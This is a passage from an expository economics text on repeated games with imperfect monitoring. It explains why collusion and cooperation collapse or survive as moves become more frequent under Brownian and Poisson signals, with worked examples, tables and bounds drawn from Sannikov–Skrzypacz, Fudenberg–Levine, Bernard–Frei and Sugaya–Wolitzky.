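The firms could avoid the cost of false alarms if they could punish with transfers of future profits instead of price wars. In the numerical example, they might take turns as monopolist, with one producing 1/2 while the other produces nothing. Only the idle firm is tempted to cheat. To deter it, the firms could agree to extend the current monopolist's turn whenever the price is low.

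That agreement gives the monopolist a reason to cheat, because it can push the price down and prolong its own turn by producing more than 1/2. The price falls in the same way whichever firm overproduces, so rewarding the monopolist for a low price also rewards it for overproducing.

Sannikov and Skrzypacz show that every scheme of this kind fails by adding the two firms' incentive constraints together. Suppose that the firms produce q₁ and q₂, and that either can produce a small amount ε more. With P(Q) = 1 − Q, the extra output earns the first firm about ε(1 − Q − q₁) and the second about ε(1 − Q − q₂) per unit of time. Together they are tempted by

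ε(2 − 3Q),

which depends only on total output. It is positive whenever Q is below 2/3, the total in the static equilibrium, so any restriction of output leaves some temptation to deter.

The two deviations have the same effect on the distribution of prices, so the total deterrent depends only on how the sum of the firms' future profits varies with the price. If one firm always gains what the other loses, the sum is constant and the total deterrent is 0, so strengthening the deterrent for one firm weakens it equally for the other. To deter both, the firms have to reduce the sum of their profits after low prices, which brings back price wars triggered by false alarms.

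Payments between the firms don't help either if one receives exactly what the other pays, because they cancel out of the sum just as shifts in future profits do. The lysine producers made such payments work, but they relied on separate reports of each company's output.

When firms cannot tell which of them cheated, they can only use punishments that reduce their combined profits. These punishments can still support some cooperation in fast play if the evidence arrives as sudden bad news. Under continuous noise, the evidence is too weak to justify the lost profits, so collusion disappears.

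### How profit rises and then falls with speed

Faster moves still reduce the gain from cheating, and the calculation behind the workshop example shows how this combines with the weaker evidence. If each firm produces q, it earns q(1 − 2q). A slight increase in its own output would earn it 1 − 3q per additional unit, since it sells more at a price of 1 − 2q but lowers the price of everything it already sells. Under the harshest threat, the highest payoff from producing q is

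v = q(1 − 2q) − (1 − 3q) × (σ/√Δ) × Φ(−z)/φ(z).

The last term is again the cost of false alarms. It rises as Δ falls, because σ/√Δ grows much faster than Φ(−z)/φ(z) shrinks.

1 − 3q is also the proportion by which each firm cuts its output below the static level of 1/3. This cut raises profit by less than (1 − 3q)/9, so collusion is worthwhile only if (σ/√Δ) × Φ(−z)/φ(z) is below 1/9. With daily moves, the cutoff must therefore be about five standard deviations below the expected price. At r = 10 per cent, a threat triggered so rarely can enforce an output cut of only about 0.1 per cent.

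The best collusive profit depends on how severe a price war the firms can sustain, which in turn depends on details such as their capacity. Sannikov and Skrzypacz therefore calculate two bounds. For the lower one, the firms punish by returning to their static outputs for ever, which they can always do. For the upper one, they punish by driving profits to 0 for ever, which may be more than they can do. The bounds also cover asymmetric play and balanced money transfers. For r = 10 per cent and σ = 0.03, they are:

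| Period length Δ | Profit the firms can secure | Profit they cannot exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 0.111 | 0.124 |
| 5 years | 0.123 | 0.124 |
| 1 year | 0.122 | 0.123 |
| 3 months | 0.120 | 0.121 |
| 1 month | 0.117 | 0.119 |
| 1 week | 0.112 | 0.115 |
| 3.65 days (100 moves a year) | 0.111 | 0.113 |
| 1 day | 0.111 | 0.111 |

At 100 moves a year, the firms can earn at most 1.5 per cent more than in the static equilibrium, although splitting the monopoly profit equally would give each 12.5 per cent more. The highest profit they can sustain rises and then falls as periods get shorter. With periods of twenty years, the threat of returning to static outputs comes too late to deter cheating. Shorter periods make the threat effective, but as they become shorter still, false alarms use up more of the gains, until the firms earn no more than they would without an agreement.

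Comparing one-day and two-day periods shows why the evidence becomes less useful. Suppose the firms judge each day separately, with a cutoff where the normal density is 0.01. The probability of a false alarm over two days is then 0.0066. If they could commit to the same output for both days, they could apply a single test to the two-day average price. For a test that deters two days of cheating equally well, the probability of a false alarm is 0.0049, about a quarter less. Firms that can change their output daily can't use this test, because each would adjust its output on the second day after seeing the price on the first.

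If the firms could openly choose Δ before they started, they would choose an intermediate value. But if each firm chose its own Δ in secret and expected to collude afterwards, it would make Δ as small as possible so that it could adjust its output to the latest price. Both firms would do this, and the collusion they expected would fail.

### When patience brings collusion back

Now suppose that Δ stays fixed and the firms become more patient. As with the yearly count of complaints, a lower r lets them use a stricter test, here a cutoff further into the tail. The normal distribution has no lower limit, so they can keep moving the cutoff further out as r falls, and the best payoff approaches half the monopoly profit as r approaches 0.

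The firms therefore reach full collusion if r goes to 0 before Δ does. If Δ goes to 0 first, they earn no more than the static equilibrium payoff, and lowering r afterwards does not help.

When the laboratory is judged by its discoveries, patience cannot restore cooperation once the periods are too short, but with Brownian signals, enough patience can restore it at any fixed speed, at least in principle.

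In practice, more patience would barely raise the firms' profit. At 100 moves a year in the numerical example, the most they could earn is 0.1127 with an annual discount rate r of 10 per cent, 0.1135 at 1 per cent and 0.1141 at 0.1 per cent. To reach 0.12, they would need r to be roughly 10^(−37). The probability of a low price falls so steeply in the tail that even a much larger threat allows only a slightly stricter cutoff. Any real partnership has some risk of breaking up, which adds to r, so firms that move this often can't expect patience to make up for their speed.

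### Beyond the simple price model

Sannikov and Skrzypacz extend the result from cartels to partners whose joint profit depends on the sum of their efforts plus Brownian noise. Each partner receives only a share of the profit but bears the whole cost of his or her own effort, so each is tempted to work too little. The partners can't tell from the profit who has slacked, and as Δ approaches 0 they again do no better than in the static equilibrium. The proof assumes that effort doesn't have increasing returns and that its marginal cost rises at a constant or increasing rate.

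In the basic duopoly, average prices over very short periods vary without limit and can be negative, which is unrealistic. Sannikov and Skrzypacz therefore examine a second model, in which each price depends on the one before and tends to return to a level set by total output. In their simulation, prices under collusion and under competition are so far apart that an observer could tell at any moment whether the firms were colluding. Even so, collusion is impossible when the firms move fast enough.

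The price level shows whether the firms have held back output over some time, but a firm considering cheating cares how much its next short period of overproduction will show. That period moves the price by an amount proportional to Δ, while random shocks move it by an amount proportional to √Δ. The ratio of the two is therefore proportional to √Δ, as in the basic model. For this case Sannikov and Skrzypacz only sketch a proof, which covers symmetric play and assumes that profits vary smoothly with the price. An equilibrium in which each firm's output depends only on the current price replaces the single static output as their benchmark.

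The theorems also leave out some complicated strategies. A firm could randomize its output and keep the result secret. It would then know better than its rival what price to expect, which could help it detect cheating. Sannikov and Skrzypacz find that the main known strategies of this type still produce false alarms at a rate of order √Δ per period. They conjecture that no private strategy can sustain collusion in the limit, but have not proved it.

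### Ways out of the result

Unlimited fines would make collusion possible. The firms could sign a contract under which both pay a third party whenever the price falls below a cutoff. Sannikov and Skrzypacz show that with no limit on the fine, the firms can come arbitrarily close to the monopoly profit at any speed, because they can set the cutoff so low that the price almost never falls below it when neither firm cheats.

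Suppose firms move daily and each produces half the monopoly output. To earn 0.1125, barely more than the static 0.111, each would have to pledge a fine of about 10^26 times its annual collusive profit. As Δ approaches 0, the necessary fine grows without limit, so firms with finite wealth return to the static equilibrium.

Another exception arises when cheating changes the signal's variance, because the Brownian result assumes that cheating changes only the average. Fudenberg and Levine show that in their two-action game, if cheating makes the signal even slightly more variable, players can reach almost full cooperation when periods are very short, because they can punish extreme values in either direction. For example, when cheating raises the standard deviation by a tenth, a value more than four standard deviations from the mean is over four times as likely after cheating as after honest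 play, and this ratio hardly changes as Δ falls. When cheating makes the signal less variable, some cooperation survives if the reduction is large enough. Sannikov and Skrzypacz exclude both cases in their 2010 paper because players who watch the whole path of a Brownian signal can measure its variance precisely even over a short time, and would see the cheating at once.

A smooth signal is often the sum of many small events, such as individual sales. In *Repeated games with frequent signals*, Fudenberg and Levine (2009) find that the outcome of very fast play then depends on the probability distribution of the events and on how many each signal combines. When the events follow a binomial distribution, the outcome matches that of the Brownian model. An analyst therefore can't apply the impossibility result to a price series just because it looks continuous.

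Limits on production offer a more practical way around the failure of collusion. Sannikov and Skrzypacz prove that symmetric collusion still fails when production costs rise with output, and that asymmetric collusion also fails as long as marginal costs don't rise at an increasing rate. A strict capacity limit violates that condition because the cost of another unit at full capacity is effectively infinite.

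Suppose neither firm can produce more than the monopoly output. The firms take turns, with one producing at capacity and the other producing nothing. After each period, the active firm pays the idle one an amount equal to the monopoly output multiplied by the observed price. The active firm cannot produce more, and if it produced less, it would still owe payment for the full monopoly output. The idle firm receives the whole industry's revenue whatever it produces, and that revenue is highest when it produces nothing. Neither firm gains by cheating, and over time the two share the full monopoly profit at any speed of play.

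If Δ is small, the firms don't need an enforceable contract. They can cap the payments after extreme prices, and a firm that refused to pay would save an amount of order √Δ but lose its share of all future collusion. The payments must be in money, though. Promising longer turns as monopolist is not enough, because the range of future profits that the firms could still promise each other shrinks faster than √Δ. With money, the scheme works because the capacity limit removes the ambiguity in the price, since only the idle firm can make total output too high.

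## Which punishments still work when play is fast

Capacity limits are only one way to make transfers work in fast play. Sannikov and Skrzypacz (2010) show in general which punishments two players can still use as the period length Δ shrinks. Value burning remains worthwhile only after sudden events. Transfers of future payoffs also work with continuous news, but only if the signals distinguish one player's cheating from the other's.

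### Two kinds of news

Their analysis covers any steady flow of information, in which news does not depend on earlier news and follows the same probabilities as long as the players keep to the same actions. By the Lévy decomposition, every such flow is the sum of a Brownian part and a Poisson part. For the members of a chemicals cartel, the Brownian part might be futures prices, which they can follow almost continuously, though each small movement means little. The Poisson part might be occasional news of a large client's order, which can reveal a good deal about secret discounts.

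Sannikov and Skrzypacz prove that players with very short periods gain almost nothing from any use of information beyond the following:

- They use Brownian news only for transfers, never for value burning.
- They make these transfers linear, so that twice the movement in the signal shifts twice the payoff.
- They respond to sudden events separately from the Brownian news of the same period.
- They ignore the possibility of several events in one period.

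The reason lies in how fast different quantities shrink with Δ:

| Quantity | In one period | Per unit of time, as Δ shrinks |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from cheating | Δ | constant |
| False alarms from a single sudden event | Δ | constant |
| Two events in the same period | Δ² | falls to 0 |
| Extra deterrence from reading an event together with that period's Brownian news | Δ^1.5 | falls to 0 |
| False alarms from a Brownian cutoff that deters cheating | about √Δ | grows without limit |

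Responding to events rarer than order Δ adds too little deterrence to matter, as with double complaints in the workshop. The last row shows the problem that the firms in the price model could not overcome. *Supplement to "The Role of Information in Repeated Games with Frequent Actions"* (Sannikov and Skrzypacz, 2010) proves the general result that if players destroy value of order Δ per period in response to Brownian news, they gain deterrence of only about order Δ^1.5.

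What remains is a simple condition without Δ in it. Suppose a deviation gains a player G per unit of time, lowers the drift of a Brownian signal by m and raises the rate of some bad event by n. Let the player's total discounted future payoff rise by β for each unit by which the signal exceeds its expected value, and fall by D after each event. The deviation does not pay if

G ≤ βm + Dn.

If the aim is to maximize the players' combined payoff, Brownian news may only move payoffs from one player to the other, so their two values of β must add up to 0. Their two values of D may add up to more than 0. Any such positive sum is burned value, and it lowers their combined payoff by λC(D₁ + D₂) per unit of time, where λC is the rate of events under honest play. For the workshop judged by complaints, this reproduces the loss of g/(λD/λC − 1) per partner.

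Each event must also be informative on its own. If an event is only 1 per cent more frequent after cheating, each partner loses 100 times the gain from cheating when value is burned to deter it. Sannikov and Skrzypacz therefore expect frequent, uninformative events to act much like Brownian news, though they offer this as an intuition and haven't proved it.

### The same partners under different evidence

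Sannikov and Skrzypacz illustrate the restrictions with two partners who share their revenue equally. Each either works or shirks. If both work, each earns 2 per unit of time. If only one works, the worker earns −1 and the other earns 4. If both shirk, which is the static equilibrium, each earns 0. A partner who shirks while the other works therefore earns 2 more than if both worked.

Suppose first that the partners see only their joint revenue, a Brownian signal whose drift falls by 3 if both are working and one stops. The first partner will keep working only if β₁ is at least 2/3, and the second only if β₂ is at least 2/3. But β₁ and β₂ must add up to 0, so the partners cannot both work.

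The partners can still take turns working. When only one works, only that partner is tempted to deviate, and would gain 1 by stopping. Stopping lowers the drift by 4, so β = 1/4 is enough to deter the worker. The resting partner has β = −1/4 and no wish to start working. Together they earn 3, an average of 1.5 each, which is less than the 2 each would earn if both worked but much more than nothing.

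Turn-taking did not help the partners in the 2007 model because their marginal cost of effort rose with the amount of effort, which made it wasteful for one partner to do all the work. In this example, effort is all or nothing.

Suppose the partners instead learn about their joint performance through sudden losses, which arrive at a rate of 0.25 when both work and 3.25 when one shirks. A loss does not show who shirked either, but losses are 13 times as frequent when one partner does. If each partner gives up 2/3 of a unit of future payoff after every loss, shirking reduces a partner's expected future payoff by 3 × 2/3 = 2, which exactly equals the temptation to shirk. When both work, each gives up 0.25 × 2/3, or about 0.17, per unit of time and keeps 1.83.

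Partners do best when each has a separate noisy record, such as individual sales, whose drift falls by 3 when that partner shirks. A partner gains 2/3 for each unit by which their record exceeds expectations, and the other partner loses the same amount. This gives both a reason to work without changing their combined payoff.

| Evidence the partners see | Best arrangement in fast play | Highest equal payoff for very patient partners |
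|---|---|---|
| Joint revenue, Brownian | Take turns working | 1.5 |
| Joint revenue, in occasional large payments | Take turns working | 1.5 |
| Joint losses, as sudden events | Both work, burn value after a loss | 1.83 |
| One Brownian record each | Both work, transfer future payoffs | close to 2 |

The second row covers good news, which cannot support any cooperation between fast-moving partners in symmetric play. Sannikov and Skrzypacz find that good news becomes useful once play can be asymmetric, because partners can attach a transfer to each payment that arrives.

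### Why transfers survive at high speed

The records are no more accurate than the revenue signal. If the noise in each record has a standard deviation of 1 over a year, it has a standard deviation of 0.052 over a day, while a day of shirking lowers the record by only 0.008. A cutoff rule applied to daily records would cause far too many price wars.

The linear transfer has no cutoff. A partner who shirks for a day gains 2/365, or 0.0055, but lowers their own expected transfer by 2/3 × 3/365, which is also 0.0055. On a typical day, chance moves about 0.05 between the partners, nine times as much. These accidental transfers are this scheme's false alarms, but they are as likely to favour one partner as the other, and whatever one loses, the other receives. Halving the period splits each day's evidence in two and leaves the deterrent unchanged.

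Transfers involve some loss because the partners have no money to hand over. A partner who is owed a higher future payoff receives it by resting while the other works, and during those spells they earn 3 in total instead of 4. The frontier of payoffs they can promise each other is therefore curved. A move along a tangent to the frontier ends slightly outside it, by an amount proportional to the square of the move, and the partners have to give up that much payoff to return to it.

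Each period's transfer is of order √Δ, so the loss it causes, which scales with the square of the transfer, is of order Δ. Over the 1/Δ periods in a unit of time, these losses add up to an amount that does not depend on Δ. Sannikov and Skrzypacz give this amount as rκβ²/2, where κ measures how sharply the frontier bends. It shrinks as the players become more patient.

The quadratic cost also explains why the transfers should be linear. Small movements of a Brownian signal are evidence of cheating roughly in proportion to their size, so the cheapest way to achieve a given level of deterrence under this cost is to make each transfer proportional to the evidence. Transferring a fixed sum based on whether the record was above or below average would cost the partners about 57 per cent more for the same deterrence.

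A strictly linear rule would sometimes call for a transfer larger than the relationship is worth. In their supplement, Sannikov and Skrzypacz deal with this by ignoring any movement larger than Δ^(1/3). When Δ is a millionth of a unit of time, this cutoff is ten standard deviations, so the partners almost never discard anything. The price-war schemes relied entirely on extreme values for deterrence, but this scheme doesn't use them.

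### Telling one player's deviation from another's

The partners don't need a separate record of each one's work, as long as their deviations move the available signals in different proportions. Suppose both partners see the joint revenue and a record of the first partner's work alone, each with independent noise of the same size. Shirking by the first partner lowers both signals by 3, while shirking by the second lowers only revenue.

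The partners can then reward the second partner for high revenue at the first partner's expense, with a weight of 2/3. This gives the first partner a new reason to shirk, since lower revenue now brings that partner a transfer. A weight of 4/3 on the first partner's record offsets both this incentive and the original temptation, so both partners work even though only the first has an individual record.

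Levine and colleagues state the requirement in two parts, which Sannikov and Skrzypacz adapt to fast play:

- *Individual full rank*: each of a player's possible deviations changes the signals in a way that no mixture of that player's other deviations can reproduce.
- *Pairwise identifiability*: no mixture of one player's deviations changes the signals in the same direction as a mixture of the other player's deviations.

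A single Brownian signal can never satisfy the second condition if both players can affect it, because the signal can only go up or down. With two or more signals, the condition normally holds unless the players' roles are exactly alike.

When both conditions hold for every combination of actions, Sannikov and Skrzypacz (2010) recover the folk theorem for fast play. Players who are patient enough can reach any feasible payoffs above their reservation values (defined here by pure strategies), except those on the edge of this set. A discount rate that is low enough for one short period is also low enough for all shorter ones, so shortening the periods further does not require more patience. The 1994 theorem had left this question open.

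The impossibility result for price-watching firms therefore depends on what the firms see and does not apply to all fast play. Publishing each firm's sales could make collusion possible without slowing play. That would harm a cartel's customers, but similar disclosure is a practical way for partners in a useful joint project to sustain cooperation.

The conditions are qualitative, so even signals that barely distinguish the players can meet them, but such signals require more patience. Suppose shirking by the first partner lowers two signals by 3 and 1, and shirking by the second lowers them by 3 and 2. To deter both, the partners must weight the signals by 2 and −4, compared with 2/3 each for separate records. The accidental transfers then have 22.5 times the variance, so the partners need a discount rate 22.5 times lower to keep the resulting loss as small.

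The theorem covers only pure strategies and does not establish how low r must be in a given game. Sannikov and Skrzypacz only sketch the argument for more than two players. The older theorem uses a lemma that lets players whose deviations are distinguishable use transfers at any exchange rate. The lemma is correct, but its original proof was faulty, and an *Erratum* replaced it.

### When nobody can receive the transfer

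Good signals do not help if only one player stays in the game, as in the model that Fudenberg and Levine study. The signal there depends only on the long-lived player's action, so there is never any doubt about who cheated. But each opponent plays only once and cannot receive a future payoff, so value burning is the only punishment left.

Fudenberg and Levine describe a Brownian signal whose variance stays the same after cheating as a knife-edge case. If cheating raises the variance even slightly, the limit of fast play changes from no cooperation to almost full cooperation.

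The size of the change in variability still matters a great deal at any speed players could actually reach. The table below applies Fudenberg and Levine's formulas with π = 1, g = 0.5 and r = 0.1 a year, ignoring the small shift in the average. The last column gives the longest period at which the threat of losing all cooperation is enough to deter cheating.

| Cheating raises the standard deviation by | Punish values beyond | Likelihood ratio l | Payoff | Longest workable period |
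|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 4 standard deviations | 4.4 | 0.85 | 1.3 days |
| 10 per cent | 6 standard deviations | 25 | 0.98 | 29 seconds |
| 1 per cent | 10.5 standard deviations | 3 | 0.75 | 7 × 10^(−17) seconds |

When cheating raises the standard deviation by 10 per cent, faster play helps. Players who observe more often have more chances to see an extreme value, so they can use a stricter test. When the increase is 1 per cent, this works only at speeds that no physical system could reach. The abrupt change therefore appears only in the mathematical limit, and a slight effect on variance would make little difference to real players.

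If cheating makes the signal less variable, values close to the average suggest cheating. The likelihood ratio is then at most the standard deviation under honest play divided by the standard deviation under cheating. With the same payoffs, cooperation survives in the limit only if the standard deviation under honest play is more than 1.5 times that under cheating. If it is twice as large, the best payoff is 0.5.

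In Fudenberg and Levine's model, the long-lived player has only two actions. A player with more actions might be able to mix different ways of cheating in a way that leaves the variance unchanged, and they had not worked out what would happen in that case.

Fudenberg and Olszewski (2011) consider players who look at the signal at different moments. This can change the limits for Brownian signals but not those for Poisson events.

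### Players who can react at any instant

A separate line of work drops periods and lets players change their actions at any moment. Sannikov introduced this approach in 2007 for two players with Brownian signals, as Bernard and Frei (2016) recount in *The folk theorem with imperfect public information in continuous time*. He described the frontier of equilibrium payoffs with a differential equation that holds at any discount rate. News moves the players' promised payoffs along this frontier, and that movement is the continuous version of the linear transfer. Hashimoto (2010), in *Corrigendum to "Games With Imperfectly Observable Actions in Continuous Time"*, corrected an error in one of the supporting proofs by adding an innocuous assumption.

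Bernard and Frei prove a folk theorem of this kind for any number of players. Their conditions are close to those of the 1994 theorem. They also require that, when one player's payoff is as high or as low as possible, that player either have a unique best action or be distinguishable from the others.

In their construction, a group can manage with few signals. The players judge each member by a combination of signals that some other member cannot influence, and they pay any fine to that other member, who therefore cannot provoke it. In a team where each person can only work or shirk, two signals can be enough for any number of people, as long as no two people affect the signals in the same proportions.

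In Bernard and Frei's equilibria, players can change their actions at any instant, but they hold them fixed for random lengths of time and reconsider only when the accumulated news has moved their promised payoffs far enough. Being able to react instantly does them no harm because most of the time they have no reason to do so.

How patient the players must be depends on how noisy the signals are. Bernard and Frei show that the equilibrium payoffs depend on these two things only through a single quantity,

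(signal strength ÷ noise) / √r.

If the noise doubles, the players need a discount rate one quarter as high to achieve the same payoffs. In the example with separate records, accidental transfers over one year have a standard deviation of 0.94. At r = 0.1, mutual work is worth 20 to each partner, who can easily absorb a transfer of that size. At r = 1, it is worth only 2, and accidental transfers in one year could shift almost half of it. Partners who discount that heavily soon run out of future payoffs to transfer, even if the records clearly distinguish between them.

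*Continuous-Time Games with Imperfect and Abrupt Information* (Bernard, 2023) extends the analysis to two players who receive both kinds of news, at any discount rate. One example is a climate agreement whose members cannot measure each other's emissions. They can follow industrial production and atmospheric readings continuously, and they occasionally learn that a country has commissioned a coal power plant or passed an environmental law.

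In the most efficient equilibria, the players use transfers as much as possible and burn value after sudden events only to provide the deterrence that transfers can't. Bernard also covers games with a single common signal, which Sannikov's method had excluded. In some of these games the players can do no better than the static equilibrium, while in others they can still transfer payoffs, but only at certain exchange rates.

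Sannikov and Skrzypacz's bound assumes that punishments can be as large as deterrence requires. Bernard instead limits punishments to what the players can credibly promise each other at their actual discount rate. The less the players care about the future, the smaller the punishment they can impose after a new coal plant or a burst of bad press. If they care too little, they may do no better than the static equilibrium, even with both kinds of news.

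## When more interactions bring more evidence

The models so far assume that evidence arrives at a fixed rate in real time, so faster moves leave less evidence behind each move.

In many relationships, more frequent interaction brings more evidence. Suppose a buyer tests every delivery from a supplier. Deliveries pass 90 per cent of the time if the supplier is careful and 80 per cent of the time if it cuts corners. If the firms switch from monthly to daily deliveries, the buyer gets about thirty times as many results a year, each as informative as before. The shorter period then raises δ without changing the evidence in each period, just as greater patience would.

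### How much evidence cooperation needs

Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023), in *Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games*, provide a way to compare the two situations. They measure how strongly a deviation changes the signals in one period. If a signal has probability p under honest play and q after the deviation, then

detectability = Σ (p − q)²/p,

where the sum runs over all possible signals. Statisticians call this the chi-squared divergence. For the supplier it is 0.1²/0.9 + 0.1²/0.1, or about 0.11 per delivery. Nine tenths of that comes from failed tests, because a careful supplier rarely fails one.

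Their main result is a limit on the temptation that any equilibrium can overcome:

deviation gain ≤ √( δ/(1−δ) × detectability × payoff variance )

- The *deviation gain* is what a player would earn per period, on average over the relationship, by following some rule for cheating, such as defecting whenever the plan calls for cooperation.
- The factor *δ/(1−δ)* is the weight of all future periods relative to the present one. In short periods it is about 1/(rΔ).
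- *Detectability* is that of the same cheating rule, averaged over the same periods.
- *Payoff variance* measures how much the player's payoff differs from one period of equilibrium play to another. If it never differs, the others are neither rewarding nor punishing that player.

With a detectability of 0.11 and a payoff variance of 1, the largest gain from deviating that players could deter is about 1 at δ = 0.9 and 3.3 at δ = 0.99.

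The proof treats variance as something the players have to pay for. A signal deters cheating only if the player's future payoff depends on it. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, cheating can lower the expected future payoff by no more than the square root of detectability times the variance of that payoff. This loss has to outweigh the gain g from cheating now, which has a weight of (1−δ)/δ relative to the future. Each period must therefore add at least

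((1−δ)/δ)² × g²/detectability

to the variance of the player's future payoff.

Players must eventually keep the promises that create this variance, so someone with a good record has to earn more in later periods than someone with a bad one. Averaged over the relationship, each period's payoffs can support a variance of at most (1−δ)/δ times their own. Comparing this limit with the variance that deterrence requires, and taking the square root, gives the bound. A final step shows that the players can't escape it by concentrating incentives in some periods and relaxing them in others.

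Earlier bounds were derived by considering one moment at a time. At a single moment, players could let their whole future depend on the current signal, so those bounds grow in proportion to 1/(1−δ). For a Brownian signal, they loosen without limit as periods get shorter, so they rule out nothing in fast play. Sugaya and Wolitzky get the square root because players cannot make their whole future depend on the signal again in every period.

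The bound applies to every Nash equilibrium, with public or private signals, even if a neutral mediator collects all the signals and privately advises each player what to do. It therefore limits what players could achieve even with the best possible use of the evidence.

### When enough evidence is enough

If detectability is much smaller than 1−δ for every deviation, the bound forces play close to a static equilibrium (strictly, a version in which players may coordinate their actions through a common signal). Sugaya and Wolitzky also prove a partial converse. Players can sustain almost any payoffs that all of them prefer to the static equilibrium if three conditions hold:

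- Everyone sees the signals, and each player's action generates a separate, independent signal.
- The detectability of every deviation that always departs from the agreed action is more than k times 1−δ.
- Every possible signal has a probability of more than k times 1−δ.

The constant k depends on the game and on how close the players want to get to the limits of the feasible payoffs, but not on the signals or on δ. The payoffs must also vary in enough directions for players to reward one of them without rewarding all. A more general version replaces the assumption of separate signals with an identifiability condition like the one for transfers, but requires the players' deviations to differ by a definite margin.

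The condition on rare signals is needed because a signal can have high detectability and still fail to deter cheating. For example, an alarm that sounds in one of every 100 million honest periods and one of every 10,000 periods of cheating has a detectability of about 1, nine times that of the delivery test. But with π = 1, g = 0.5 and δ = 0.99, cheating for one period gains 0.005 and raises the probability of punishment by only 0.0001. Even if punishment ended all future cooperation, the expected loss would be about one-fiftieth of the gain.

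### Evidence at a fixed rate

For a Brownian signal, let the noise have a variance of 1 per unit of time and let cheating shift the drift by m. Over a period of length Δ, the detectability is e^(m²Δ) − 1, or about m²Δ when Δ is small. Over the same period, 1−δ is about rΔ. The ratio of the two is

m²Δ/(rΔ) = m²/r,

which does not depend on the period length. Faster moves divide the evidence into smaller pieces, but they divide impatience into equally small pieces. The ratio is the square of the quantity that determined payoffs in Bernard and Frei's continuous-time model.

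Sugaya and Wolitzky describe fast play with a fixed discount rate as an edge case between their two results. Detectability and 1−δ shrink together, so neither result alone determines whether players can cooperate, and the answer depends on the details of the game.

They show how wide this gap is in a prisoner's dilemma where mutual cooperation pays each partner 1, cheating adds 1 to the cheater's payoff, and each partner has a separate record that is nearly Brownian. When play is very fast, the partners need a ratio of at least 1/(5ε) to earn 1 − ε each, and a ratio of about 1/(0.295ε²) is enough if they can also use a public coin toss. With m = 3 and r = 0.1, the ratio is 90, so with the coin toss they can earn about 0.81 each, but they cannot average more than 0.998.

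The same ratio can be worked out for the examples in earlier sections. For a Poisson signal, it is (λD − λC)²/(λC r) when periods are short. At r = 0.1 the ratios are:

| Players and evidence | Detectability ÷ (1−δ) | Result of very fast play |
|---|---|---|
| Two firms that see only the price | 174 | No collusion |
| Two partners with a separate record each | 90 | Both work, with transfers |
| Workshop judged by complaints, symmetric play | 40 | Three quarters of full cooperation |
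| Laboratory judged by discoveries, symmetric play | 13 | No cooperation |

The firms cannot collude, even though they have nearly twice as much evidence as the partners with separate records. If each firm is supposed to produce 1/4, a firm can gain at most 0.0156 by deviating. For that gain, the bound requires a firm's profit to have a standard deviation of only 0.0012, about 1 per cent of the collusive profit. The bound would easily allow collusion at any speed.

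The collapse that Sannikov and Skrzypacz found in 2007 happens because the price doesn't show which firm cheated, so the firms can only punish cheating in ways that reduce their combined profits. A shortage of total information is not the cause. A second price series with the same weakness would not help the firms much, but a noisier signal could help if it distinguished between them.

### Fresh evidence from every move

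When each move produces its own signal, faster play lowers 1−δ but leaves detectability per period unchanged. If the success rate drops from 0.9 to 0.8, the ratio of detectability to 1−δ is about 0.11/(rΔ), which doubles when the players move twice as fast.

In the earlier example, the two partners each gain 2 per unit of time by shirking. Suppose that after each move, a separate test of each partner's work succeeds with probability 0.9 if that partner worked and 0.8 if not. Shirking for one move gains 2Δ and raises the chance of failure by 0.1, so to deter it, each failure must transfer 20Δ of that partner's future payoffs to the other partner. The table compares this with the Brownian records, whose drift falls by 3 when a partner shirks. Its last two columns show the standard deviation of the transfers that chance alone causes in a year.

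| Period length Δ | Ratio, Brownian records | Ratio, test after each move | Accidental transfers, Brownian records | Accidental transfers, test after each move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 135 | 13 | 0.94 | 2.4 |
| 1 week | 98 | 58 | 0.94 | 1.2 |
| 1 day | 91 | 406 | 0.94 | 0.44 |
| 1 hour | 90 | 9,700 | 0.94 | 0.09 |
| 1 second | 90 | 35 million | 0.94 | 0.0015 |

The Brownian records are better evidence than the tests when the partners move monthly, but the tests are better when they move daily. At even higher speeds, luck hardly affects what each partner earns.

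This holds only if each test stays as accurate when the move it checks is smaller. If the buyer tests individual parts and orders the same number of parts a year, splitting them into more deliveries adds no tests, and the evidence again arrives at a fixed rate. The amount of evidence depends on how many independent readings the players get per year.

More readings also don't make it possible to tell who caused a joint result. *Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games* (Cavounidis, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with the same success rates. Two firms see only whether the market price is high or low. It is high with probability 0.9 if both restrict output, 0.8 if one cheats and 0.1 if both do. With π = 2 and g = 1, the most that each can earn in an equal split is 1, however close δ is to 1, as long as they don't randomize. A low price is only twice as likely after one firm cheats,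 so by the formula for symmetric play, deterring cheating lowers each firm's payoff by g/(2 − 1) = 1. Faster interaction has the same effect as greater patience here too, so it doesn't remove this loss.

Capitaine and colleagues study players who agree to choose their moves at random in set proportions. The players see each other's actual moves, so every round adds evidence about whether each of them is keeping to the proportions. One of the tests, which is updated as this evidence comes in, keeps the probability of ever punishing an honest player below a level chosen in advance.

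The buyer could test the supplier by keeping a score that starts at 1, doubles after each failed delivery and is multiplied by 8/9 after each one that passes. If the score reaches 1,000, the buyer stops buying for good. A careful supplier has at most a one in 1,000 chance of ever reaching that score. A supplier who always cuts corners reaches it after about 160 deliveries on average, which takes 13 years with monthly deliveries, five months with daily ones and a week with hourly ones.

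In exchange for a low rate of false alarms, the strategy lets a supplier cut corners for a while at little risk once a long run of passes has brought its score far below 1. Capitaine and colleagues therefore prove that this strategy deters only cheating at a constant rate. The formula for the cost of deterrence is stricter, because it requires that a player gain nothing by cheating at any point in the relationship.

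### Many readings with the same error

Real evidence often falls between the two cases. An inspection machine with a faulty setting may misjudge every delivery in the same way, and running it more often does not correct the setting. The theorems above don't cover this situation because they assume that noise is independent from one period to the next.

A standard statistical formula illustrates how much can be lost. If every pair of n readings has the same correlation ρ, their average is as precise as the average of

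n/(1 + (n−1)ρ)

independent readings. With ρ = 0.1, 1,000 readings are worth about 10 independent ones, and a million are worth no more than that either, because the formula can never exceed 1/ρ. For the buyer, the difference between pass rates of 0.9 and 0.8 over 1,000 independent tests is more than ten standard deviations. With the correlated tests it is about one, so a careful supplier could easily look like a cheat.

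The formula describes a buyer trying to judge a constant level of conduct. If the supplier cuts corners only on some days, the buyer can compare those days with the others, and an error that affects all days equally cancels out. The buyer can't make this comparison if the supplier has cheated from the start.

Errors may also fade with time. If the correlation between two readings falls by a factor of e for each day between them, a year of readings tells us no more about average conduct than about 180 independent readings would, even if the machine takes one every second. So beyond a certain speed, evidence about average conduct again arrives at a fixed rate.

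### Why the total can hide the difference

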